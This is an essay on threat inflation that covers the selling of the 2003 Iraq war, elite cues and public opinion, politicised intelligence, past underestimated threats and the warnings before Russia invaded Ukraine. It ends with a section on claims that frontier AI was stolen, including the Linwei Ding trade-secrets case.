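Most Americans also accepted the claims behind the campaign. In late 2002 polls, between 70% and 90% said Saddam Hussein would sooner or later attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. In one poll, 69% said Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which was more than the intelligence agencies claimed.

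In October 2002, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force against Iraq, and many of them gave the nuclear threat as a main reason. *Influence from Abroad*, by the political scientists Hayes and Guardino, points out that most Senate Democrats voted in favour. Among them were John Kerry, John Edwards and Hillary Clinton. Some Democrats objected loudly, including Senator Robert Byrd, whom Hayes and Guardino quote as complaining that "We stand passively mute in the Senate today". But the party as a whole did not mount a visible, united opposition.

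A problem with this test is that Democratic leaders may have kept quiet because voters were already frightened, in which case the leaders were following the public.

Beliefs about Iraq were also slow to change after the invasion. A year later, when searches had found no weapons, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had had them. This counts against even Snyder's claim that democracies correct their errors quickly. Approval of how Bush was handling the war fell from 71% to between 41% and 46%, but Kaufmann attributes this to American casualties and continuing resistance in Iraq.

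### Kaufmann's five reasons

Kaufmann gives five reasons why the marketplace of ideas failed:

1. The administration changed the question that people were debating.
2. It controlled the release of intelligence, including the white paper.
3. A president has far more authority on national security than any critic.
4. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not provide an effective check.
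5. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

Kaufmann thinks the first four factors are built into American politics and could cause similar failures again. He is less sure that the September 11 attacks were necessary, since a government might find some other shock to use.

The president's authority forced critics to answer the administration's claims one at a time, so they rarely got to present their own account of Iraq. It also let officials discredit independent experts. When international inspectors reported no sign of a nuclear programme, Vice President Cheney said on television that their director was wrong and that his agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. Kaufmann considers the agency's record on Iraq better than that of its alarmist critics. But in a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors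 by 52% to 36%.

Careful wording also helped link Iraq to the attacks of 11 September in the public's mind. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers with other weapons, "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". A listener could easily conclude that Iraq had helped the hijackers, though Bush did not say so.

### From containing Iraq to deterring an attack

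Before 2002, the main question about Iraq was whether the United States could stop it from attacking its neighbours. Most experts and politicians thought the United States could do this without overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that Iraq could not use weapons of mass destruction even if it acquired them, because "any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration".

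Advocates of war had little hope of winning that argument. Instead the administration asked whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans directly, or give weapons to terrorists who would. Kaufmann explains the effect with work by the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker. The side with fewer supporters loses a debate over a single question, but it can win by introducing a second question that splits its opponents, if people come to see the new question as more important.

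An invented legislature of 100 members shows how the majority can change:

| | Would go to war to prevent a direct attack | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein anyway | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Thought containment was working | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

Containment wins by 60 votes to 40 when members vote on whether Iraq's neighbours are safe. War wins by the same margin when they vote on the risk of an attack on Americans, although nobody has changed their mind about the neighbours' safety. The 25 members who switch may even notice that the question has changed, but once they agree that an attack on Americans matters more, they have little choice but to vote on that basis.

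Kaufmann's historical example is slavery. The party of commercial and industrial interests won only two of the 15 presidential elections from 1800 to 1856, because a stable majority favoured farmers. Re-formed as the Republican Party, it made slavery the main issue, which divided the Democrats, and won in 1860. Kaufmann admits there is no evidence that Bush's officials thought about Iraq in these terms, but he argues that politicians who want to overturn a settled policy naturally shift the debate to issues that divide their opponents.

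The new question also made other claims easier to believe. If Saddam Hussein was planning to kill Americans, he had a reason to build nuclear weapons, so people may have asked for less proof that he was building them. A politician who said that Saddam probably did not intend to attack the United States also risked looking soft on a dictator.

Many moderates and liberals who distrusted Bush heard from Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, that Saddam Hussein was too reckless to deter. Pollack made this claim in a book, and at least ten members of Congress cited him at hearings. He based it largely on seven decisions Saddam made between 1974 and 1993, most of which Kaufmann finds fairly ordinary. In a conflict with Iran in the 1970s, for instance, Saddam gave up half of a disputed waterway, and in return Iran abandoned the Kurdish rebels it had been arming against him.

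After 11 September, it was reasonable to ask whether a hostile government might arm terrorists, but officials inflated the threat when they answered. They never seriously explained why Saddam Hussein, who had held on to power for decades, would invite his own destruction, and the October 2002 intelligence estimate judged that he was holding back.

### Who spoke on the evening news

If the public takes cues from leaders, it matters whom television news quotes. Hayes and Guardino's *Whose Views Made the News* (2010) analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. It found that the networks quoted administration officials more than anyone else, and that coverage on the whole favoured war. Anti-war groups and Democrats who opposed the war were "barely audible". Critics appeared often, but most were foreign, including Iraqi officials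 and the leaders of countries such as France.

Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008) describes an earlier version of a study of prewar coverage, which examined 908 stories on ABC and CBS. Overall, 34% of quotations supported the war, 35% were neutral and 30% opposed it, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. But 40% of the anti-war quotations came from Saddam Hussein and his officials, another 17% from other foreign sources and 8% from the United Nations. Many Americans therefore heard the arguments against war from Saddam and his officials, whom they had good reason to distrust.

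The conservative Media Research Center reached a different conclusion. In the month before the October vote, the three networks broadcast 58 clips of Democratic members of Congress and 19 of Republicans, according to Fox News' *Media Bias in Favor of Democrats*. On every network, at least half of the clips that took a clear side on the war resolution opposed it. The two counts are compatible. The center counted only members of Congress, during the one month when they were debating the resolution, and found 81 clips, or roughly one per network each evening. Hayes and Guardino covered nearly eight months and included the administration.

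Reporters could produce this coverage without favouring the war. Arsenault and Castells (2006), in *Conquering the Minds, Conquering Iraq*, cite research on the news-writing convention of opening a story with an announcement from a major figure. A president's claim therefore goes at the top even if it is doubtful, and less prominent critics come further down.

### Why Democratic voters did not follow

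Many Democratic voters did not move towards the president, even though the division and silence among their own leaders should have led them to. When the invasion of Iraq began, more than 90% of Republicans supported it, but in many polls fewer than half of Democrats did. Hayes and Guardino describe this as the widest party divide at the start of any major American war in modern times.

*The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* (Hayes and Guardino, 2011) attributes Democrats' and independents' opposition to the Iraq war to foreign critics. The study compared news coverage with nine surveys of more than 5,700 people, a sample size given by Ithaca College, where Guardino taught. Democrats and independents responded to foreign officials' objections, especially if they followed politics closely. Zaller's model predicts this pattern for people who hear a message and find it agreeable.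 The evidence is not conclusive, because attentive Democrats may have had other reasons for turning against the war at the same time.

Distrust of Bush is another possible explanation. The political scientist Gary Jacobson, whom Good Authority quotes, found that Republicans who did not believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction supported the war more than Democrats who did. Voters' feelings about the president evidently affected their support for the war more than their beliefs about the threat did. *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy*, in The Monkey Cage, replies that the foreign critics are a detail of the Iraqi case and that cues were still crucial. But it is hard to say in advance what the theory predicts if a cue can come from a French minister, or make people do the opposite of what a leader wants.

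### Alarms that fail, and leaders who follow

In *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, Mueller (2018) doubts that the campaign for war persuaded many people. In early 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, 55% of Americans already favoured invading Iraq with ground troops. From August 2002 until the war, support stayed within four points of that figure except twice. It rose briefly to 63% around Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, and it rose again in the last poll, when the war was starting and people rallied behind the troops.

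Much of the disagreement with Kaufmann is about which polls to count. Kaufmann measures the rise in support for war from the low point in August 2002 to mid-March 2003, days before the invasion. Excluding the polls around Powell's speech and the start of the war reduces that rise from about 16 points to nine at most. Kaufmann's figures show a larger rise in support for invading without allies or United Nations approval, from 20% in June 2002 to 55% in March 2003. But that support had already reached 45% in August, when the campaign was only beginning. Mueller allows that the campaign may have stopped support from falling.

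Kaufmann overstates how much official rhetoric caused the belief that Iraq was behind the attacks of 11 September. Arsenault and Castells cite a poll from 13 September 2001 in which 78% of Americans already thought Saddam Hussein was somehow involved. In the later polls that Kaufmann cites, the share was between 45% and 66%. The questions were worded differently, but officials were at least partly exploiting a suspicion that people had formed on their own.

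Mueller compares threats to products that leaders can offer but the public chooses whether to buy. Americans have largely ignored warnings about genetically modified food, and many have been unmoved by those about global warming. The cases in this table, drawn from Mueller and from Hayes and Guardino, show that public opinion can follow leaders only loosely.

| Case | What leaders did | What the public thought |
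|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | The president sought war; Democratic leaders in Congress strongly opposed it | Supporters of the two parties were about 20 points apart |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | The president sought war; Democratic leaders were divided or quiet | The parties' supporters were much further apart than in 1991 |
| Syria, 2013 | The president and congressional leaders of both parties backed limited air strikes | Most people opposed them |
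| Islamic State, June 2014 | Two prominent senators called the group a threat to the country's existence | 17% wanted to send ground troops |
| Islamic State, after it beheaded American hostages | Officials gave similar warnings | More than 40% wanted to send ground troops |

If cues from leaders alone shaped public opinion, Democratic and Republican voters would have been further apart over war with Iraq in 1991 than in 2003, and the public would have supported the strikes on Syria. Warnings about the Islamic State were dramatic from the start, but it was a series of videos that changed public opinion.

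Public fear can also last without much encouragement from leaders or reporters. In 1954, about 40% of Americans thought communists inside the United States were a great danger. Over the next ten years, press coverage of the subject fell by about 90%, but the share of Americans who were worried barely declined.

Mueller says that an alarm succeeds when it strikes a "responsive chord", but this is hard to test because the main way to tell whether it struck one is to see whether it succeeded. He also reports evidence against this explanation. Stanley Feldman and his colleagues found that well-informed Democrats and independents who came across arguments against the Iraq War in newspapers were more likely to oppose it, which suggests that public opinion depends on which arguments people are offered.

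Zaller has moved some way towards Mueller's position. In his 2012 article *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he stands by the three-step model but says his book gave too much weight to opinions that leaders induce and too little to those they cannot easily shape.

### When a cue works

Trust in the speaker seems to matter most. Voters in both parties heard Bush's arguments, which did well with Republicans and poorly with Democrats. A president can often expect some extra deference when a war begins, but this is not guaranteed. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) finds short-term rises in support at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. RealClearPolling's *Mr. Dooley Was Right*, however, reports a 2026 YouGov poll in which only about a third of Americans supported President Trump's air war against Iran. Republicans favoured the war by more than three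 to one, while 84% of Democrats opposed it.

Leaders' cues also work better on unfamiliar subjects. Kaufmann suggests that if Americans had argued about Iraq for years, as they have about abortion, the administration could not have changed the question under debate so easily. But the effect of cues varies even among related subjects. Mueller describes counterterrorism experiments by Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza in which people followed leaders' cues on one policy, ignored them on a second and moved in the opposite direction on a third.

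Public support depends on the proposed response as well as the threat. Americans saw photographs of Syrian children apparently killed by chemical weapons, and Mueller does not suggest that they doubted the attack. They opposed the air strikes because they feared being drawn into another war in the Middle East. In 2002 the administration presented war with Iraq as a way to prevent an attack on Americans that many people already expected.

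Finally, a cue is stronger when no trusted leader contradicts it, and leaders are least likely to contradict it when the public is already afraid. By 2016, 77% of Americans said the Islamic State was a serious threat to the existence or survival of the United States. President Obama often reminded his staff that terrorism killed far fewer Americans than falls in bathtubs. His advisers worked hard to stop him from saying so in public because they worried he would seem insensitive to people's fears.

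## Why threats are exaggerated, and when they are underestimated

Elite cueing can explain why people accept an exaggerated warning, but not why anyone issued it. Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism, the theory that societies partly create their own threats through shared beliefs. Their "domestic politics" category covers both people who benefit from alarm and leaders who pressure analysts, so the table divides the explanations slightly differently.

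| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interests: people exaggerate dangers that bring them money or support | Officials are calmer in private than in public | People with nothing to gain are just as alarmed |
| Psychology: people sincerely see too much danger | Officials are as alarmed in private as in public | Alarm rises and falls with political need |
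| Honest uncertainty: the evidence pointed the wrong way | Analysts in countries with different policies reach the same conclusion | Judgements harden without new evidence |
| Politicisation: leaders push analysts towards an answer | Judgements harden when leaders want them to | Analysts resist on the questions leaders care about most |
| Shared fears: a society agrees on who is dangerous | The same weapon causes alarm in one country's hands and not in another's | Alarm follows changes in the facts |

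### Who gains from alarm

Friedman's chapter for the Cato Institute starts with who pays for defence and who benefits. Suppose a new radar network costs $3 billion, or $20 for each of 150 million taxpayers, and supports 10,000 jobs. Few taxpayers will study radar to save $20. The workers, the manufacturer and the officers who will run the network have good reason to argue that enemy bombers are a threat, and nobody has as strong a reason to dispute it.

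By the same reasoning, we can expect governments to neglect some threats. If a response would hurt a few people badly and help everyone else slightly, those few will resist and the government will probably do little. If both the costs and the benefits fall on organised groups, those groups will argue in public, and voters will hear both sides.

Agencies also prefer threats that suit the work they already do, as the Air Force did in the 1950s. Friedman cites the FBI, whose reluctance to chase drug criminals is why the United States has a separate drug agency. Agencies give little publicity to a danger that would force them to reorganise, even if it is serious. When an old enemy fades, the agency that fights it may become more alarmist to protect its budget.

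Rivalry between agencies ought to expose some exaggerated threats. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy disputed the Air Force's figures. Friedman thinks such disputes are now less common, partly because each service has received about the same share of the defence budget every year since the Kennedy administration. The services therefore gain more by arguing for a larger total budget than by attacking each other's claims.

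Presidents mostly repeat what the agencies tell them, because overruling an agency takes time and political capital. But a president who wants to cut the defence budget or end a war has reason to play a danger down, and one who wants to start a war has reason to play down the risks of the war itself. The Bush administration exaggerated the threat from Iraq's weapons, while CIA papers predicting a difficult occupation had little influence on its plans.

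Friedman suspects that scholars blame misperception too often because it lets them offer to correct leaders' mistakes without accusing anyone of lying. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that any particular official was dishonest. Friedman also accepts that new leaders come to believe the exaggerations they grow up with, which makes the theory hard to test. An official whose agency benefits from a threat may sincerely fear it, and that fear may be justified.

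### Power and the sense of danger

Friedman and the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy both think power leads countries to exaggerate threats, but they explain it differently. In Friedman's account, a strong and safe country can fight unnecessary wars without serious harm to itself, and its leaders have to frighten the public into supporting them. In *The Damocles Delusion* (2025), Pomeroy argues that powerful people really feel more threatened. They don't depend on others, so they pay less attention to them and rely more on gut feelings, stereotypes and what they already believe.

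In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually use it against them. Some participants led a country much more powerful than the neighbour, with a 90% chance of stopping the programme by attacking it. For the others, the two countries were equally powerful and an attack had a 10% chance of success. Participants who led the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

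A second experiment, with 1,434 American adults in May 2024, added a weak country whose attack had a 5% chance of success. The table shows how much higher participants scored when they led the powerful country than when they led the weak one.

| Measure | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.24 |
| Other countries nearby will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7 points | 0.15 |
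| The situation is urgent | 7 points | 0.37 |
| Risky military action now is better than possible losses later | 7 points | 0.96 |
| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10 points | 0.45 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10 points | 1.21 |

Pomeroy treats urgency, confidence and willingness to take risks as signs of intuitive thinking, and finds that they account for the whole effect on perceived intentions. But a leader with a 90% chance of success can calmly reason that it is better to act now, and one with a 5% chance has a good reason not to. The large differences at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence about psychology. The difference in perceived intentions is better evidence, because the odds of a successful attack are no guide to what the neighbour wants, but that difference is small.

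Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO expansion and Ukraine as threats. The link held after controlling for ruling-party membership, but people who trust official news might have got both beliefs from that news.

The last study used a computer model to measure how closely words were associated in 300 volumes of American foreign-policy records from the Cold War, about 142 million words in total. Words for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Most of the records were internal papers, which counts against the idea that officials only pretend to be afraid in front of voters, although they may also exaggerate to colleagues to win resources. However, the words for strength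 included "able" and "capable", and an official's writing in a memo that the United States is able to meet a threat doesn't show that feeling strong made the official afraid.

Pomeroy uses "inflation" to mean perceiving more threat than standard theories of international relations predict, not more than the evidence supports. The experiments do not establish how worried a person should be about a 10% chance of nuclear attack, so the powerful may have worried too much or the weak too little. Pomeroy also cites an earlier experiment in which stronger countries' leaders perceived less threat. A sense of power may well make people slightly more fearful, but effects this small could not alone have produced an estimate of Soviet missiles 35 to 50 times too high.

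### Pressure or honest error over Iraq

The political scientist Robert Jervis began studying the Iraq estimates believing that political pressure explained them, but he changed his mind. He gave his reasons in a 2010 letter to The New York Review of Books. As far as he could tell, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. American analysts had reached most of theirs before the pressure began. And if pressure determined the estimates, it should also have made the CIA link Saddam Hussein to al-Qaeda. The administration badly wanted the CIA to do so, but the CIA kept refusing.

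Jervis thought the agencies' reading of Saddam was wrong but "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives" (quoted in the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*). Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, so it was hard to believe that he had given up his weapons and was putting up with sanctions anyway. Pollack adds in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the agencies already believed Iraq had active weapons programmes in the late 1990s, when President Clinton had no use for more alarming reports. Pollack had argued for the invasion and so had a reputation to protect, but the dates support his account.

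Thomas Powers, whose review had prompted Jervis's letter, replied that foreign governments were less convinced than Jervis thought. Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball, the source for the claim about mobile laboratories. This is a good objection. Powers also thought that an error so large and so convenient for the White House was unlikely to be innocent. The size of the error is a weaker objection, because analysts who all start from the same false assumption can get everything wrong without any pressure.

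Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues that the intelligence on Iraq was politicised in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark*, a 2011 essay for the think tank FPRI. He distinguishes bullying analysts from the subtler pressure of asking them the same question repeatedly until they realise which answer is welcome. Until mid-2002, he writes, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Then their conclusions became more ominous. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but the October estimate gave a range of 100 to 500. The higher figure came from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war, not from new information.

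The theory of politicisation predicts judgements that harden without new evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Not all of Rovner's examples fit. He includes a confident CIA claim from August 2002 that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, but the CIA had held that view since April 2001, long before the campaign for war.

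The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the argument between Jervis and Powers suggests. Analysts needed no pressure to believe that Iraq had weapons, but pressure is a good explanation for why they sounded much surer in late 2002. They also had a three-week deadline, which could have led them to fill gaps with old figures. Jervis accepts that there was "politicization late in the day". In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), he conjectures that analysts saw by the end of 2002 that war was coming and stopped doing serious work, which would explain why they did not reconsider when inspectors found nothing. Rovner adds that the agencies had published their conclusions and would have had to admit error in public.

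Pressure on intelligence agencies is hard to prove even with good records. Leaders are supposed to question intelligence, and The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes Jervis as suspecting that people call such questioning diligence or bullying depending on which side they are on. One useful sign of pressure is that officials question reassuring reports harder than alarming ones. Pfiffner blames a rigid mindset among policymakers and says the Bush administration challenged, pressured and bypassed the agencies when their work did not fit its expectations.

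Leaders can also sincerely fear a danger but mislead the public about how soon it might come. Jervis concludes that the American and British governments really feared that Saddam might one day arm terrorists. They expected this only in the long run, if at all, but let the public think it was close.

### Fears that a society shares

Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but hardly any Americans worry about them. Constructivists use cases like this to argue that a weapon becomes a threat partly through shared beliefs about its owner. A simpler explanation is that Britain does not want to attack. But people also learn from one another whom to regard as hostile, and those beliefs can outlast the reasons for them.

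Shared beliefs also affect what politicians dare to say. In a 2011 review of the Thrall and Cramer volume, Kreps describes Cramer's argument that a norm of militarised patriotism led Democrats to vote for the Iraq War to avoid looking weak. In the same book, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz think Kaufmann exaggerates the president's advantage and underrates the media's independent role.

Friedman reaches a similar conclusion by starting from self-interest. Defence analysts in Washington hope for government jobs, so few of them risk saying that a threat is small. The fewer who say it, the riskier it becomes for the rest, until exaggeration turns into a convention that people follow without thinking about their careers. Experts then behave the same way whether self-interest or shared belief motivates them, so ordinary citizens, who gain nothing from alarm, are a better test. Americans' persistent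 worry about domestic communists after 1954 fits shared belief better than self-interest.

### False alarms are easier to study

The competing explanations rest mostly on alarms that scholars already knew were false. Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007), for example, examines early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the 2003 Iraq War as instances of inflation. Such cases can show how exaggeration happens, but not how common it is. Kreps warns that generalising from Iraq could lead scholars to expect inflation too often.

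Suppose officials issue 100 warnings, of which 70 are sound and 30 are false, and rely on secret evidence for 24 of the false ones. A researcher who studies only the false alarms finds secret evidence in 80% of them and may conclude that it indicates a false alarm. But if officials also relied on secret evidence for 56 of the 70 sound warnings, that is 80% too, and a warning based on secret evidence has a 30% chance of being false, the same as any other.

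Inquiries have the same bias. Jervis doubts that many people would have cared how overconfident the agencies were if American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Correct warnings rarely lead to an investigation, so any bad reasoning behind them usually goes unexamined.

Assessing many forecasts together would be fairer, since a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that the standard solution is to take all the battles that generals give a 70% chance of success and check whether they win about 70% of them. Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, defended the intelligence on Iraq by arguing that all such estimates are probabilistic, but the October 2002 estimate stated its main claim about chemical and biological weapons as a fact.

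A researcher writing for Good Authority counted estimates of foreign nuclear programmes since the 1960s and found that American agencies underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. The researcher calls Iraq in 2003 a major exception. But the agencies have tended to overestimate how many countries would build nuclear weapons at all.

### Dangers that governments missed

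At the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely year for the first Soviet atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

After the missile gap, the agencies underestimated the Soviet ICBM force. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, in March 1963 they saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, and they expected it to offset the American lead by other means, such as missile defences. A later estimate in the State Department records forecast 250 to 350 Soviet launchers by mid-1965. But the build-up continued, and the arms agreement of 1972 froze the Soviet force at 1,618 ICBM launchers, including those under construction,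 against 1,054 American ones. The agencies may have described the evidence of 1963 correctly, but they wrongly expected the Soviet Union to remain content with a smaller force.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was harder to detect. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme, hiding part of it behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, though American officials suspected a weapons plant. Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

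Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War is also usually listed among the underestimated threats. In September 2002 Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that the best estimates before that war had put Iraq at least five to seven years from a bomb, and that "the experts were flat wrong". Kaufmann disputes this. International inspectors later judged that Iraq had been at least 18 months, and probably four to five years, from making enough uranium for one bomb. It had finished eight of the 90 separators for its first enrichment plant, and one of 120 centrifuges for a trial plant. Iraq also had a plan to build a single bomb quickly from the fuel of its research reactors, but had not begun to carry it out. Kaufmann's figures strongly support his case on timing, but they don't show that the agencies had known the size of the programme, much of which Iraq had hidden.

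Interests and pressure can lead people to underestimate threats as well as exaggerate them. Michael Rubin argues that presidents seldom abandon a diplomatic initiative because of inconvenient intelligence, so analysts may feel pressure to find that a negotiating partner is keeping its promises.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In late 2021 the United States began warning that Russia might invade Ukraine. Unlike the Bush administration's claims about Iraq in 2002, these warnings would soon be tested by events. In early December officials gave the press satellite photographs and an estimate that Moscow was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. In February they said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for the evidence, a State Department spokesman replied that the declassified information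 was the evidence. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces did so six days later.

The public could check some of this, because commercial satellites photographed the troops, but could not check what Putin intended. Several allied governments had doubts. France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that his country's intelligence services had thought Russia would choose not to invade because it would lose too much, and Russia did suffer heavy losses after it invaded.

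Writers who study threat inflation can also underestimate threats. A Cato Institute essay written between 2020 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine called Russia's 2014 action there "a one-off" and said the idea that Russia was on an expansionary mission had little substance. This bad forecast does not discredit the essay's whole argument, but it shows that a writer can give too much weight to an adversary's reasons for caution, as well as to its reasons for aggression.

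The United States correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but overestimated the Russian army, which many officials expected to take Kyiv within days. Goldstein argued in *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and the Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022) that Russia's conventional forces had proved weaker than many Americans had imagined, and that the war therefore did not justify expanding the Pentagon's budget.

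### How correcting one error encourages another

Analysts who cannot get better evidence can still change how much proof they require. Suppose an agency suspects 100 factories of hiding a weapon, and 20 of them are.

| Standard of proof | Real programmes reported, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 4 |
| Loose | 18 | 32 |

An agency that has just missed a real programme will feel pressure to loosen its standard. If doing so catches eight more programmes but raises 28 more false alarms, the change is worthwhile when missing a programme does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. After an embarrassing false alarm, the agency will want to tighten its standard, and will then miss more real programmes. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error, as satellite photographs did in 1961.

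Estimates of Soviet forces were too high in the late 1950s and too low for much of the 1960s. Critics such as Pipes's panel then demanded a gloomier view when the estimates were already becoming too high again. In 2002, Rumsfeld cited the supposed underestimate of Iraq in 1991 to argue against reassuring estimates. The attacks of 11 September had also made leaders less willing to tolerate small risks of disaster. After the weapons did not turn up, many people doubted American intelligence, and some therefore doubted its warnings about Ukraine.

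Estimators of Soviet forces sometimes deliberately leaned towards the worst plausible case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains their reasoning that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to excessive military spending. But they rarely considered that Soviet plans might depend partly on American ones. If the United States builds missiles to close an imaginary gap and the Soviet Union builds more in reply, the overestimate has increased the real threat.

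### What a weak claim leaves open

Kaufmann's tests can identify a bad argument, but they cannot settle whether the danger exists. In 1980, the Soviet Union was hiding a huge biological weapons programme. An analyst who argued then that the lack of evidence proved how well Moscow was hiding it would have been right about the programme but failed the test for circular logic.

Someone who hears a worthless argument should therefore keep their original estimate. If they thought there was a 20% chance that a country had a secret weapon, and an official offers only a circular argument that it does, they should still put the chance at 20%, rather than lower it to zero because the official exaggerated.

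A poor argument for a threat can be evidence against it when the people making the argument have seen all the intelligence and are trying hard to persuade. If the best they can offer is a forged contract for uranium, they probably have little else. This inference fails when they are withholding better evidence to protect a source. In February 2022, American officials would not reveal how they knew Putin was planning to invade Ukraine, and people who concluded that the officials had no good evidence were wrong.

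## What has been claimed about theft of frontier AI, and on what evidence

Since 2024 American companies and officials have accused several Chinese companies, and one Chinese engineer, of stealing frontier AI. Reports of AI theft cover four different acts, and proof that somebody committed one of them is not proof of the others:

1. Copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model.
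2. Taking trade secrets, such as chip designs or training methods, through an employee or by hacking.
3. Using a model without authorisation, for example from a country where its maker does not sell it.
4. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the other model's answers but not to its weights.

One project can involve more than one of these. For example, a company in Beijing that wants to distil an American model usually has to get round a ban on access first.

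### Copying model weights

Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she explained that a thief who copied a model's weights would have its abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could modify it freely. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, so copying them out is difficult but possible. Copying four terabytes takes about nine hours at one gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection.

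In 2024 researchers at RAND said that frontier AI companies could improve their security in many areas immediately, but would need to invest heavily over the longer term to resist sophisticated attackers. They were warning about what thieves could do, not reporting a theft. Two years later Toner told the Senate that the companies were still vulnerable to hackers and insiders. She listed three thefts of AI trade secrets, one involving training methods, one hardware and one training data, but none involving the weights of a frontier model.

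A public list like this is weak evidence that no one has stolen weights, because victims may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The first theft on Toner's list took place at OpenAI in 2023, and the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

### Secrets taken by hackers

The attacker at OpenAI got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. Such secrets are easy to steal because a useful one may be a single sentence long. Researchers also carry them in their heads when they change jobs.

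In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. The weights of a leading model are roughly as large, so their size alone would not prevent theft, although AI companies may guard them better than Mercor guarded its data. Toner named no culprit for either theft.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The third theft is the best documented, because prosecutors had to show their evidence to a jury. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not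 mention model weights among the stolen material.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

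In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. He upheld the seven theft convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An American judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no reasonable jury could have convicted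 on the evidence. The ruling counts strongly against the prosecutors' espionage case, but it does not establish what Ding intended.

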